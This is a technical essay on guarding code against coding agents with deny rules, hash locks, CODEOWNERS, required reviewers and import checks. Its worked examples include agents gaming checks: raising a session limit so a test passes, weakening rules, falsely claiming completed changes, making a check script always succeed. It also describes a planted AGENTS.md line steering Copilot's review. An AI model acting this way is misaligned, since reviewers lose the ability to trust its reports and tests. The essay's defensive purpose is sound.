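Next, the developer asks the agent to show the five latest invoices on Dana's home page. This time the agent does it properly, by adding a new function to `billing`.

1. The model asks to edit `billing/invoices.py` and `web/home.py`. Neither path matches a deny rule.
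2. No ask or allow rule matches either, so the result depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode Claude Code asks the developer, and in a mode that accepts edits it goes ahead.
3. The agent runs the tests in the sandbox. The test program can write its temporary files and reports in the project folder, but not in `auth`.

The lock did not block this task, because the home page needed to call `auth` but not change it. If `auth` has a stable interface, most feature work should also only need to call it. Hiding a design decision inside one module, as Parnas recommended, therefore also makes that module easier to lock.

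### Locking part of a file

`billing` is harder to protect. Most new features add something to it, so the team cannot close the whole folder, but the function that compares the account on an invoice with the customer's should rarely change. The simplest solution is to move that function into a file of its own and lock the file. Where that is impractical, the team can lock a section of a file with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. Even a small change to the text almost certainly produces a different hash. The team stores the hash of the approved section, and an automated check in each build computes it again:

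```
fail the build if hash(section now) ≠ stored hash
```

The technique predates coding agents. In 2015, Facebook released Hack Codegen, a library for generating code. Its engineers wanted to regenerate files whenever a definition changed, which would erase any edits made by hand. They considered a warning comment in each file but feared that people would overlook it. Instead, the library wrote a hash of the file's contents at the top so that a check, such as one before each commit, could detect later edits. Engineers still needed to write some parts by hand, so the library let them mark sections that it left out of the hash and preserved when it regenerated the file.

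In *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks*, the developer James Phoenix protects hand-written code from agents with the same method Facebook used to protect machine-written code from people. Phoenix puts comments before and after a finished function and stores the function's hash in the first comment. A hook checks the hash while the agent works, and a build check covers changes made by people or other tools. To change the function, a developer updates the code and the hash and labels the commit as an unlock, so a reviewer can see the change was deliberate.

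A hash lock in the build detects a change afterward, whereas a closed file prevents it. The hash lock also fails on harmless edits, such as a reformatted line. The team could keep the stored hashes in a file that the agent cannot write to, which would give stronger protection than Phoenix's comments. The locked section should also include any helper functions that the comparison depends on, since the hash covers only the text inside that section.

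### When honest work needs the file

Some changes belong in `auth`, such as adding login by text message or fixing a bug in the session code. An agent that cannot edit the module may give up, or it may put the code in `web` instead and make the design worse.

The deny rule also blocks edits to `auth` that the security team has approved, although the team's change rule allows them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) studied how often this kind of mismatch occurs. Yan collected 870 apparent security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that covered each whole rule, including any condition or approver it named. Only 4.4% of the rules had one by the strictest standard, and about 14% to 17% did by looser standards. Rules often included a condition that a pattern cannot express, such as publishing a package only when making a release.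 The estimates leave out hooks and build checks, which a team could use to enforce more of its rules.

A team could replace the deny rule with an ask rule, so that a person decides each time. This works if the person pays attention, but the developer at the keyboard may not be on the security team. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see constant prompts stop reading them. It reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because developers no longer had to approve each routine command. A team could therefore use the sandbox for ordinary work and reserve prompts for a few protected files, since people are more likely to read prompts carefully when they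 are rare.

OpenAI (2026) describes a different arrangement for its own staff, in which administrators set limits that users cannot override. Requests to go beyond the sandbox can go to a second agent, which approves low-risk ones without interrupting anyone. However, a second model's judgement is a poor substitute for the security team's on requests involving the `auth` file.

For a module that changes a few times a year, it is probably better to keep the deny rule and open the folder deliberately. The agent describes the change it needs and stops. A member of the security team then makes the change by hand or runs a session under a profile that allows it, and the merge gate still requires approval. Each change takes the team extra time, so the protected set has to stay small. Phoenix advises locking only a handful of trusted functions and warns that an agent facing too many locks may claim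 to have made changes it didn't make. Phoenix offers no measurements to support this, but Al Hasan and Biswas catalogued many cases of agents making unsupported claims about their work.

### When the code moves

A path rule protects a location, so the protection doesn't follow code that moves. If the team moves its session code from `auth` to a new folder called `identity`, the deny rule still covers only `auth`, and the session code is open to the agent. The move causes no error, because a pattern that matches no files is still valid.

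While the lock works, the agent is unlikely to put its list of file locations out of date, since moving a file means deleting it from its old location, which the lock also blocks. The risk is that people reorganise the code and forget to update the list. This may be uncommon, since Ghimire and Damian found few wrong locations in instruction files. But the agent can often work around an outdated location in an instruction file, while an outdated lock leaves the login code unprotected.

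A team can catch many such cases with a build check that fails if any pattern in the protected list matches no files. It can also reverse the list and name the folders that the agent may change. In a Codex profile, that means making the project read-only and then making `web` and `billing` writable. A new `identity` folder would then be read-only by default. If the team forgot to add a folder the agent needed, legitimate work would be blocked and somebody would soon notice. The reversed list is more annoying to maintain in a young project, where new folders appear every week, than in an established one.

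### When the fault is in another file

Locking the `auth` module does not prevent the agent from adding a page that never calls it, nor does it prevent the fault in the invoice export page. That edit changes only `web` and `billing`, which are not protected, so the software allows it. Protecting those modules too would prevent the fault, but it would also block nearly all feature work.

The direct import of `storage` into `web` gets through for the same reason. One of Yan's examples is a nearly identical rule, that one service module must never use another's database layer. Yan found no built-in Claude Code control that matched it, because those controls work with tools, commands, paths and network addresses. They can't represent one module using another, which depends on what the new code contains.

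Even so, a file lock makes review easier. Someone reviewing the export page can assume that the agent did not change how `auth` identifies Dana, and can concentrate on what the new code does with that identity. This guarantee covers only sessions that run with the lock. Claude Code's settings do not restrict Codex or a colleague editing by hand, so a team that wants the same assurance for every change also has to check for edits to protected files at merge.

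## Requiring a named reviewer for protected code

A merge gate applies to every proposed change, whether a person or a tool wrote it. A team can let an agent edit `auth` on a branch and still require the security team's approval before the branch is merged. A merge gate fits the invoicing team's change rule more closely than a file lock, which also blocks edits the security team would approve.

### The case for letting the agent propose anything

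Suppose the company wants to add login by text message. An agent that cannot write to `auth` can only describe the change. If the agent can write to `auth` but needs the security team's approval to merge, it can write the code, run the tests and submit a finished diff, which the team only has to read. If the team rejects the diff, the company has lost some computing time and an hour of a reviewer's time.

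Reviewers can also use judgement. A path pattern matches any edit to `auth/session.py`, whether it raises the session limit to 30 days or lowers it to 15 minutes. A person who knows why the limit exists can tell these changes apart, and can ask whether the failing test is out of date. Reviewers also enforce rules that no test covers, such as the design constraints that Yu and colleagues collected.

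In its guidance on governing agents, GitHub recommends human review for all changes to a repository and warns against exempting agents from checks that apply to people. It treats the person who started the agent as the first reviewer and says that whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. A named reviewer who will have to explain a fault in `auth` has a good reason to read the diff carefully, but also needs time to do so, and GitHub notes that agents are already among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations.

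### Ownership files

On GitHub, a text file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which code. Each line has a file pattern followed by one or more people or teams. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub asks the owners for a review.

That request is only a notification. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that an administrator must separately turn on a setting that requires an owner's approval before the merge. Without it, somebody may merge a change to `auth` before the security team responds to the request.

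If several lines match a file, the last one wins. Take these two lines:

```
/auth/    @invoices/security
*.py      @invoices/developers
```

The second line removes the security team as reviewer for every Python file in `auth`. Swapping the lines fixes this, so general patterns should go at the top and protected folders at the bottom. In Claude Code, by contrast, no later or narrower rule can override a deny rule.

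Mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file tend to remove protection without blocking anyone's work. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access to the repository. Paths are case sensitive, so `/Auth/` doesn't match `auth`. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone opens the file on its website, but a valid pattern for the wrong folder produces no error.

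When a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so a team that wants two people to read each change to `auth` needs another mechanism.

### The required-reviewer rule

GitHub's required reviewer rule, which became generally available in February 2026, lets an administrator require a set number of approvals from members of a chosen team for changes to files that match listed patterns. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files and folders.

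The rule belongs to a ruleset, a group of conditions that administrators keep in the settings of a repository or a whole organisation. Unlike CODEOWNERS, a ruleset can't be edited through a pull request. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, one rule can name up to 15 teams and require between zero and ten approvals from each. If a team's number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request but doesn't wait for its approval. Patterns can also have exceptions, marked with an exclamation mark, which CODEOWNERS doesn't support.

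GitHub presents the rule as an addition to CODEOWNERS files, which can name individuals. The rule accepts only teams, so repositories that belong to a personal account can't use it.

### A configuration for `auth`

The invoicing team saves this file as `.github/CODEOWNERS`:

```
*                     @invoices/developers
/auth/                @invoices/security
/billing/access.py    @invoices/security
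/.github/             @invoices/security
/.claude/             @invoices/security
AGENTS.md             @invoices/security
CLAUDE.md             @invoices/security
GEMINI.md             @invoices/security
REVIEW.md             @invoices/security
SKILL.md              @invoices/security
.mcp.json             @invoices/security
```

`billing/access.py` holds the function that compares the account on an invoice with the customer's. The `.claude` folder contains the agent's deny rules. The last file lists outside tools an agent may call, and the five above it contain instructions for agents. Those names have no leading slash, so they match in any folder.

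An administrator then creates a ruleset for the main branch:

```
Require a pull request before merging     on
Require review from code owners           on
Dismiss stale approvals on new commits    on
Required reviewers                        security, 2 approvals
    file patterns                         /auth/**

/.github/**
Who may bypass these rules                nobody
```

The agent again raises the session limit to get the failing test to pass.

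1. The agent pushes its branch and opens a pull request that changes `auth/session.py`.
2. GitHub finds the last matching line in CODEOWNERS and asks the security team for a review.
3. A developer outside the security team approves. The merge stays blocked, because neither the owner requirement nor the two-approval requirement has been met.
4. A member of the security team sees 30 minutes become 30 days, requests changes and explains that the test is wrong. Normally that reviewer must now approve before anyone can merge.
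5. The agent restores the limit and corrects the test. GitHub discards the developer's approval, since it applied to a different diff.

The fifth step prevents someone from adding unreviewed code to an approved pull request. GitHub also offers a milder setting that keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last person to push has approved. GitHub recommends discarding old approvals if a team is worried about unreviewed additions, which is a reasonable concern when an agent keeps pushing fixes after approval.

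Requiring two approvals can be awkward for a small team. If a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, to create a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval towards the required number. A two-person security team therefore couldn't provide both approvals for a change that one of its members had asked Copilot to make. It would need to add a third member or require only one approval.

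The export page change never reaches the security team because it touches only `web` and `billing/invoices.py`. The team could add itself as a reviewer on all changes in `billing`, with zero required approvals. This would give it a chance to notice the missing account check without holding up other work.

### Protecting the rules themselves

GitHub uses the CODEOWNERS file on the branch that will receive the pull request, so an agent that deletes the `/auth/` line and edits `auth` in the same pull request still needs the security team's approval. But if CODEOWNERS itself has no owner, the agent could avoid needing that approval by removing the line in one pull request and changing the code in the next. GitHub therefore advises assigning an owner to the file.

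GitHub looks for a CODEOWNERS file in `.github`, then in the top folder, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. If the team keeps its file in `docs`, a new one in `.github` would override it.

The `/.github/` line also covers the build workflow files, which define the automated checks. An agent that can change a workflow can remove the test that its code fails. When GitHub previewed the required-reviewer rule, its example required two approvals for workflow files, so the invoicing team's ruleset follows a common pattern. Any person or program with write access can also report that a required check passed, unless an administrator accepts the result only from a specific app.

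Instruction files need an owner because one edit can change how agents behave in many later sessions. An edit can also affect the review of the pull request that contains it. Since July 2026, Copilot's code review has read its instructions from the proposed branch so that developers can try out new ones before merging (GitHub, 2026). A pull request that changes a session limit could therefore also add a line to AGENTS.md telling reviewers to ignore session limits, and Copilot would read that line while reviewing the change. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch instead.

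The bypass list can undo all of these protections, because it lets administrators exempt roles, teams or apps from a ruleset. There is no reason to include an agent's app. An agent also should not run with the credentials of someone on the security team, because GitHub would record an approval from that account as the person's own.

### Whether Copilot's approval counts

Until recently Copilot could comment on a pull request but not approve it. In September 2026 GitHub began a public preview in which Copilot can submit approvals that count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature as off by default, with controls at the enterprise, organisation and repository levels. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

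GitHub states that an approval from Copilot satisfies the required-approval rule just as a teammate's does, so Copilot can meet a plain requirement such as "one approval". A requirement for the owner's approval, or for two approvals from the security team, also depends on who approves, and GitHub mentions no exception for Copilot in its description of the feature.

The rules for owners and teams suggest that Copilot cannot meet either requirement. An owner must be a user or team with write access, and the required-reviewer rule counts only members of the named team. According to GitHub's instructions for requesting reviews, Copilot reviews through a bot account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. In the thread *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, 0gajun asked about listing an app as an owner, and someone replying on GitHub's behalf said that ownership files didn't support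 apps. Users in the thread later asked GitHub to let them add apps to teams instead.

That thread is several years old, and GitHub may have changed the rule or made an exception for its own reviewer. A team can check by turning on Copilot approvals in a test repository, opening a pull request that needs an owner's approval, and seeing whether Copilot's approval meets that requirement. Whatever the result, administrators can leave `auth` and `.github` off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

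An owner can be a bot. The commit *chore(.github): add auto-approve bot to codeowners* made a bot an owner so that its approval would count as an owner's review. Fullstory, a software company, set up owner teams whose only member was a bot, and listed the people in each group in a separate file in the repository, which developers change through ordinary pull requests. Here the list and the bot's account need as much protection as CODEOWNERS, because whoever controls them can influence what merges.

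### Whether software should approve protected code

The main argument for automated approval is speed. Many edits to `auth` are trivial, such as a corrected comment or a renamed variable, and each may wait a day for someone on the security team. Copilot usually responds in under 30 seconds. A more thorough review, which GitHub recommends for security-sensitive code, costs an estimated $0.25 to $5 in AI credits. Copilot also doesn't tire after many diffs, and a model may spot a missing access check that a person overlooks.

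A team can get nearly all the benefit of Copilot's review without letting its approval count. Every Copilot review includes comments and an opinion on whether to approve, even if an administrator hasn't made that approval count. The security team can read both before deciding. Counting the approval adds only the ability to merge without waiting for a person, which the change rule exists to prevent for `auth`.

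Copilot also skips dependency management files, such as `package.json`, which list the outside libraries a program uses. If `auth` relies on a standard login library, a pull request could move that library to a version with a known fault, and Copilot would not examine the changed line. Another weakness is that the author of a change can edit the instructions in the proposed branch.

Copilot may also be reviewing its own code. Since August 2026, its automatic reviews have covered pull requests by bots, including Copilot's coding agent (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer built on similar models may well miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. If a repository requires just one approval and has no owner rule, Copilot might be able to write a change to `auth` and also give the approval needed to merge it.

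Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, written when Copilot could not approve anything, advised relying on people for final sign-off. GitHub's current documentation still tells users to add a human review. Open edX, an open-source education project, reported in *Github Copilot Reviews* that its pilot had produced little useful feedback and that most participants gradually stopped using the tool. This is one project's impression, and the product keeps changing, so it is weak evidence about the current version.

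Automated approval makes more sense for help pages, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. It is a poor fit even for a comment fix in `auth`, because a path setting cannot limit Copilot to harmless edits within a file.

### How a broad pattern multiplies reviews

If people have to approve every protected change, the size of the protected set determines how much they read. The weekly load is roughly:

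```
reviews = matching pull requests × approvals per round × rounds
```

In this invented example, a company merges 100 pull requests a week, and each change to a protected file needs two approvals that take 20 minutes each. Half of the pull requests receive another push after approval, and GitHub then discards the old approvals, so pull requests average 1.5 rounds of approval.

| Pattern | Matching pull requests | Reviews | Hours a week |
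|---|---|---|---|
| `/auth/` | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| `auth/` | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| `/auth/`, `/billing/` and `/web/` | 70 | 210 | 70 |

The first two patterns differ only in the leading slash. Without it, the pattern also matches `web/auth/`, which holds the login page's styling, and `docs/auth/`, which holds help pages. The security team now spends four times as long on reviews, and most of the extra time goes to changes that don't affect who can log in.

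The widest set of patterns would at least send the export page to the security team. But 70 hours of review a week is 17.5 hours for each member of a four-person team, or 35 if agents doubled the number of pull requests. A reviewer with that workload will start to skim, much as developers stop reading constant permission prompts, and could easily fail to notice that the export page lacks an account check.

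Reviewers are more likely to read changes carefully if the list of owned files is short. The team can move sensitive functions into small files, as it did with `billing/access.py`, and use zero-approval notifications for the rest. Asking developers to keep pull requests small would also help, since a ten-line change to `auth` is hard to review when it arrives with 2,000 lines of new pages.

### When an approved file changes its meaning

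A narrow list of protected paths can also miss files that the protected code depends on. Suppose `auth/session.py` reads the session limit from `config/session.toml`. The security team approves the Python file when the limit is 30 minutes. A month later, an agent changes the limit in the settings file to 30 days. The agent has not touched `auth`, so GitHub requests a review only from the developers, even though the approved code now keeps users' sessions open for 30 days.

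Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives a precise account of this problem for approvals of deployments and of commands that agents run. The authority set of a task is the set of repository files that its run is configured to read. It includes the file presented for approval and every file reached from it through local references. An approval binds a file if it records the file's hash. If A is the authority set and S is the set of files that the approval binds, then

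```
sound:   A ⊆ S
exact:   A = S
```

An approval has authority-set integrity if it is sound, meaning that it binds everything that could change the result. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the approval must bind the whole folder, because a newly added file could also change the result. An exact approval binds nothing else, so unrelated edits never invalidate it.

The build workflow has the same weakness. `.github/workflows/test.yml` belongs to the security team, but it runs `scripts/check.sh`, which belongs to the developers under the first line of CODEOWNERS. An agent could make the script report success every time without changing the workflow. In Hossen's terms, an approval that binds only the workflow is unsound. Hossen points out that a review rule tied to one file's path also misses such changes.

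The simplest defence is to run exactly the commit that someone approved. The approval then covers every file in the repository, so any later edit, even an irrelevant one, requires a new approval. If an approval must remain valid while the code changes, Hossen recommends that the gate compute the hashes itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. That source can be the tool's own record of what it reads, a list in the repository that is itself subject to review, or a rule that covers whole folders. An agent can suggest files for the list, but the gate should not rely on its suggestions, because agents gave different lists for the same task.

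CODEOWNERS stores no hashes, but the team can apply the same reasoning to its patterns. It could move the session settings into `auth` and the check script into `.github`, where existing lines already cover them. If other tools expect the files where they are, it can add two lines at the bottom and the same two paths to the required-reviewer rule:

```
/config/session.toml    @invoices/security
/scripts/check.sh       @invoices/security
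```

Whether to protect the file that lists outside libraries is a harder choice. A new version of the login library can change how `auth` behaves, so the file should be protected. But developers also edit it whenever `web` needs a charting library, and each of those edits would then need two security reviews. The team could give `auth` its own list of libraries, if its build tools allow that.

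## Checking module boundaries automatically

The edit that puts Dana's latest invoices on the home page imports `storage` into `web` but changes no protected file, so only the developers review it. One of them may notice the new import, but the developers would have to check every pull request for such imports. A program can instead compare the imports with the team's structure rules and fail the build if any import breaks a rule.

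The result depends only on the code. A check in the build gives the same answer whoever or whatever wrote the import, and whether or not the author had read the rule. The error message can also explain the repair:

```
web/home.py imports storage/queries.py.
Only billing may import storage.
Add a function to billing/ that checks the account, and call it from web/.
```

An agent can act on this message before anyone reviews the change. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls the technique "a positive kind of prompt injection", after the attack of planting text to take control of a model. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team had Codex write custom checks with repair instructions in their messages. Each area of that product has six layers with dependencies running one way, and login code enters through a single interface. The team doesn't require a person to review pull requests, so the checks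 have to catch much of what a reviewer otherwise would. Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers, but that teams using agents need it early.

### Comparing a plan with the code

The method is much older than coding agents. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, started from the box-and-arrow sketches on engineers' whiteboards, which almost always differ from the code. In their method, an engineer supplies a plan of the program, H, as a set of arrows between modules, and a map that assigns files or functions to those modules. A tool extracts the actual relations from the code, such as which function calls which. It then uses the map to turn them into L, the set of arrows between modules that really exist. The reflexion model compares the two sets:

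```
convergences = H ∩ L     in the plan and in the code
divergences  = L \ H     in the code but not in the plan
absences     = H \ L     in the plan but not in the code
```

For the invoicing program, H contains the three allowed dependencies. After the agent's edit, L contains those three and `web → storage`, which is the only divergence.

One of the paper's examples is NetBSD, a version of the Unix operating system with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew other Unix systems drew a diagram of the modules that usually manage memory and the calls expected between them. The map from code to modules needed seven lines, because one pattern can cover a whole folder. The tool compared more than 15,000 calls with the diagram in 20 seconds and found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. The developer looked at these calls and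 concluded that they were there to make the file system faster.

Murphy and colleagues meant the method to help engineers understand programs, not to enforce a structure. If the NetBSD build had failed on every divergence, it would have rejected useful code because one newcomer had guessed wrong about that code. But they also ran the comparison on a layered program whose intended design was known, and found a few modules that broke the layering. A build check makes the same comparison but treats the plan as binding, which makes sense only once the team has agreed on the plan.

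### From imports to a failed build

A typical checker works in four steps.

1. It parses each source file and collects the import statements.
2. It works out which file or outside library each import refers to. This is harder than it sounds, since projects use relative paths and abbreviations.
3. It builds the dependency graph, with an arrow from each file to every file it imports, and assigns the files to modules, usually by folder.
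4. It tests the graph for forbidden arrows, forbidden paths and cycles.

A forbidden arrow is a direct import, like the one from `web` to `storage`. A forbidden path is a chain of imports of any length, which the checker finds by following the arrows from a starting module. Forbidding every path from `web` to `storage` would be a mistake in the invoicing program, because `web → billing → storage` is the intended design. A cycle is a path that leads back to where it began. If `billing` imported `web`, the two would form a cycle, and the company could no longer replace `web` with a phone app without changing `billing`.

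Teams often number their layers instead of listing every allowed arrow. Give `web` level 3, `auth` and `billing` level 2, and `storage` level 1. If each layer may use only the one directly below it, then

```
u → v is a layer violation if
    module(u) ≠ module(v)  and  level(u) − level(v) ≠ 1
```

The home page's import goes from level 3 to level 1, a difference of 2, so the build fails. The formula also rejects imports that go upward or sideways. However, it accepts an import from `auth` (level 2) to `storage` (level 1), because the difference is 1, even though the team's plan has no such arrow. An explicit list of allowed arrows is more exact.

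### Starting with code that already breaks the rule

Many projects would fail such a check on its first run, like the 18% of dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found already broken when somebody wrote them down. The team could fix every old violation first, but that may take months, and a build that always fails is useless in the meantime. The usual solution is to record the existing violations as a baseline, B, and fail only on new ones. If V is the set of violations after an edit, then

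```
fail the build if V \ B ≠ ∅
```

Suppose that two old pages in `web` already query `storage` when the team introduces the check. After the agent's edit, there are three violations:

```
B     = { web/reports.py → storage/queries.py,
          web/ledger.py  → storage/queries.py }

V     = B ∪ { web/home.py → storage/queries.py }

V \ B = { web/home.py → storage/queries.py }
```

The build fails and reports only the new import because the baseline lists individual files. If the baseline recorded only the module dependency `web → storage`, any later import from `web` to `storage` would pass. Even with files listed, the agent could add another query to `web/reports.py` without failing the build, because that file's import is already in the baseline.

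A baseline suits a long migration. One project in Ghimire and Damian's study was removing a library of interface components and had cut the forbidden imports from 132 to 74 by the end of the study period. A baseline would have let that work proceed while blocking new uses. In another project the count rose from 30 to 31, which a baseline check would probably have caught.

Old violations can also spread, because agents copy what they find. Lopopolo reports that Codex reproduced existing patterns, including poor ones, and that the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. So the baseline should shrink over time. Import Linter, a Python checker, helps with this because it fails by default when a listed exception no longer matches any import (Import Linter, *Contract types*). A developer who fixes an old violation then has to remove its exception too.

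Adding to the baseline should be harder. Apache Flink's *Flink architecture tests* is written for contributors to an open-source data-processing system. It tells them to avoid new violations "at all costs", but it also explains how to record one: turn on a setting, rerun the tests and turn the setting off again. An agent can follow the same steps, so the invoicing team should assign the baseline and the rules to an owner in CODEOWNERS.

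### What the tools can express

ArchUnit checks compiled Java programs, rather than their source, against rules that developers write as ordinary tests. One rule in its documentation, nearly the same as the invoicing team's, allows only the business logic, not the user interface, to access the persistence layer, which stores data. dependency-cruiser, for JavaScript and TypeScript, takes pairs of path patterns and reports any dependency from a file matching the first to a file matching the second. Its starter rules also report circular dependencies. Nx, a tool for repositories that hold several projects, restricts which projects may depend on which others, based on tags attached to each project.

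Import Linter calls its rules contracts and has five built-in types. Two of them prevent cycles between neighbouring modules and keep a set of modules independent of each other. The other three look similar but give different results for the invoicing program:

- A forbidden contract bans imports from one set of modules to another. According to Import Linter's *Forbidden*, it counts indirect imports unless the team turns that off, so a ban from `web` to `storage` would fail on the legitimate route through `billing`.
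- A protected contract lists the only modules that may import a given module directly, as Import Linter's *Protected modules* describes.
- A layers contract lets each layer import every layer below it. As defined in Import Linter's *Layers*, it would accept the home page's import of `storage`.

The table shows which imports each contract allows. The last column covers the case where an agent has created a new module called `export` and the team has configured Import Linter to read it.

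| Contract | `web → storage` | `web → billing → storage` | `export → storage` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden from `web` to `storage` | fails | fails | passes |
| The same, with indirect imports allowed | fails | passes | passes |
| Protected, only `billing` may import `storage` | fails | passes | fails |
| Layers `web`, `billing`, `storage` | passes | passes | passes |

The protected contract is the best fit. It also applies to modules that it doesn't name, which matters when agents create new folders. However, Import Linter reads only the packages listed in its configuration. If `export` is a new top-level folder, like the four modules below, the team must add it to `root_packages` before the contract can catch its imports. Keeping all the modules inside one listed package would avoid this step. The team can combine the protected contract with a layers contract:

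```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    web
    auth
    billing
    storage

[importlinter:contract:storage]
name = Only billing may import storage
type = protected
protected_modules =
    storage
allowed_importers =
    billing
ignore_imports =
    web.reports -> storage.queries
    web.ledger -> storage.queries

[importlinter:contract:layers]
name = Dependencies run downward
type = layers
layers =
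    web
    auth | billing
    storage
```

The vertical bar stops `auth` and `billing` from importing each other. Among these four modules, the two contracts allow only the three dependencies in the plan and the two old exceptions.

### Boundaries in the build system

A compiler or build system can enforce some boundaries itself. ArchJava, which *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) cites as an early example, extended the Java language so that developers could declare a program's structure in the code. Bazel, a build system that works with many languages, has developers declare the dependencies of each part of a program. Each part also has a visibility setting that lists who may depend on it. In Bazel's notation, the invoicing team would write this in the build file for `storage`:

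```
visibility = ["//billing:__pkg__"]
```

If someone adds `storage` to the declared dependencies of `web`, the build stops. The list of modules allowed to use `storage` is defined in `storage` itself, so a new module has no access until somebody adds it to that list.

*Enforcing Architecture in an Agent-Driven Codebase* describes how Phoebe, a small company, moved to Bazel. Phoebe had first written its own program to trace imports, but found it fragile and poor at following chains of dependencies. One of its services uses a language model to conduct phone calls and must never depend on the database, even indirectly. A test in the service's build file now lists the forbidden database libraries. If a chain of imports reaches one, the build fails and prints the chain, for example from the voice service through a library for confirming shifts to the database models. A rule that checked only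 direct imports would miss this dependency, because the voice service directly imports only the shift library.

Phoebe has seen agents respond by weakening the rule, but points out that an edit to a rule is easier to spot in a diff than one more import. The move to Bazel took less than two weeks, with one developer doing most of the work. The main drawback is having to learn Bazel, which, among other things, stops a program from reading files that its developers haven't declared. Phoebe's test runs fell from several minutes to between five seconds and about a minute, because Bazel repeats only the work that a change affects.

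Bazel enforces declarations more strictly for some languages than for others. In a Python program, `billing` brings `storage` into the same build as `web`, so `web` can import `storage` without declaring it. The invoicing team would therefore still need an import check after moving to Bazel. For a program of four modules, Import Linter alone is probably enough.

### An access-management interface at Red Hat

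In April 2026, Red Hat described rewriting the interface its cloud customers use to manage roles, groups and permissions. The old and new versions shared a repository. New features that handled roles, groups or workspaces had to use the new permission system, while other new features could still use the old one. Developers knew such rules from chat messages and review comments, where no tool could check them.

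The team wrote its rules into an AGENTS.md file of about 200 lines and turned the most important ones into four lint rules, which check source code automatically and total a few hundred lines. One lint rule specifies which folders must use the new permission system and which may use the old one, so nobody has to remember the exception. Red Hat also advises writing error messages that name the right alternative, for both people and agents.

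Before these measures, agents mixed the two versions and used the wrong permission checks, and every change needed correcting by hand. Afterwards, according to Red Hat, agents usually got the structure right on the first attempt, and the lint rules caught the remaining mistakes. The team's output rose from about 12 commits a month to 53 in January 2026.

This is one team's description of its own project, without counts of violations. The team also added 23 documentation files and a large set of tests during the migration, and Red Hat credits the written rules with most of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the lint rules contributed. The lint rules are also narrow, so a page that uses the right permission system but checks for the wrong role could still pass.

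### Turning instruction files into checks

Somebody has to translate a team's written rules into contracts, and mistakes are common. Ghimire and Damian used a model to do this, then reviewed every result by hand. Of 357 sentences that stated dependency rules, they could turn only 176 into import checks. The checks initially flagged 51 rules as already broken when they were written, but review confirmed only 33. Most of the false alarms came from checks that didn't match what the rule's author meant, for instance because they missed an exception.

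*ContextCov* automates the translation and feeds the results back to the agent. The system works as follows.

1. It splits the instruction file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. A model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it into one of four groups: rules about commands, rules about code patterns, structure rules that a program can check, and design rules that need judgement.
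3. A coding agent writes a small Python program for each rule in the first three groups, tries it on the repository and revises it if it raises false alarms. Developers can inspect and edit the programs before using them.
4. While an agent works, wrappers around commands such as `npm` block forbidden uses. Other checks parse the code or search a dependency graph. For the design rules, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

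The system interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, an instruction to use `pnpm`, a tool for installing JavaScript libraries, blocks three competing tools everywhere, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder. *ContextCov* argues that a developer can correct an overly broad block, whereas a missed violation stays in the code.

The evaluation used GPT-5.2 as the coding model on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. In the first condition, the agent had only the instruction file. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 also critiqued its patches for compliance with the file. In the third, the agent received the results of ContextCov's checks. The second and third conditions allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

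| | Instructions alone | Model critique | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average feedback time per task | none | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |

The compliance gap is large, but the checks that gave the agent feedback also scored its patches. An agent that keeps revising until a check passes will score well on that check, even if the check implements the rule incorrectly. The critic model, which reviewed the finished patches, passed 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with instructions alone. *ContextCov* suggests that the critic rejected patches for other reasons, which is plausible, but that leaves no independent confirmation of the improvement.

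The 50.3% for model critique is also doubtful. For that group, the paper reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations under both the automatic checks and the critic's own review. If the critic's results appear in both places by mistake, the 50.3% isn't comparable with the other two percentages.

A model generated the instruction files from the repositories' contributor guides, settings and build files, so they may be clearer and easier to check than the files that real teams write. The 788 generated checks also reported 5,435 possible violations in the repositories' existing code. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 reports to be correct. About one in six was false, so a team should review the generated checks before letting them block a merge.

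The result for solved tasks is more independent, because the tests that decided whether a task was solved did not come from ContextCov. The agent solved 13 more tasks with ContextCov than with instructions alone. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but would not be after a standard correction for the paper's three comparisons. It is fairly good evidence that the checks did not make the agent worse at fixing bugs, and weak evidence that they made it better. Tasks also took longer, averaging 422 seconds instead of 328.

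ContextCov eliminated every violation of the structure rules in its final patches, and the remaining violations all concerned code patterns. But small bug fixes seldom need new imports between modules, so the experiment was not a demanding test of module boundaries.

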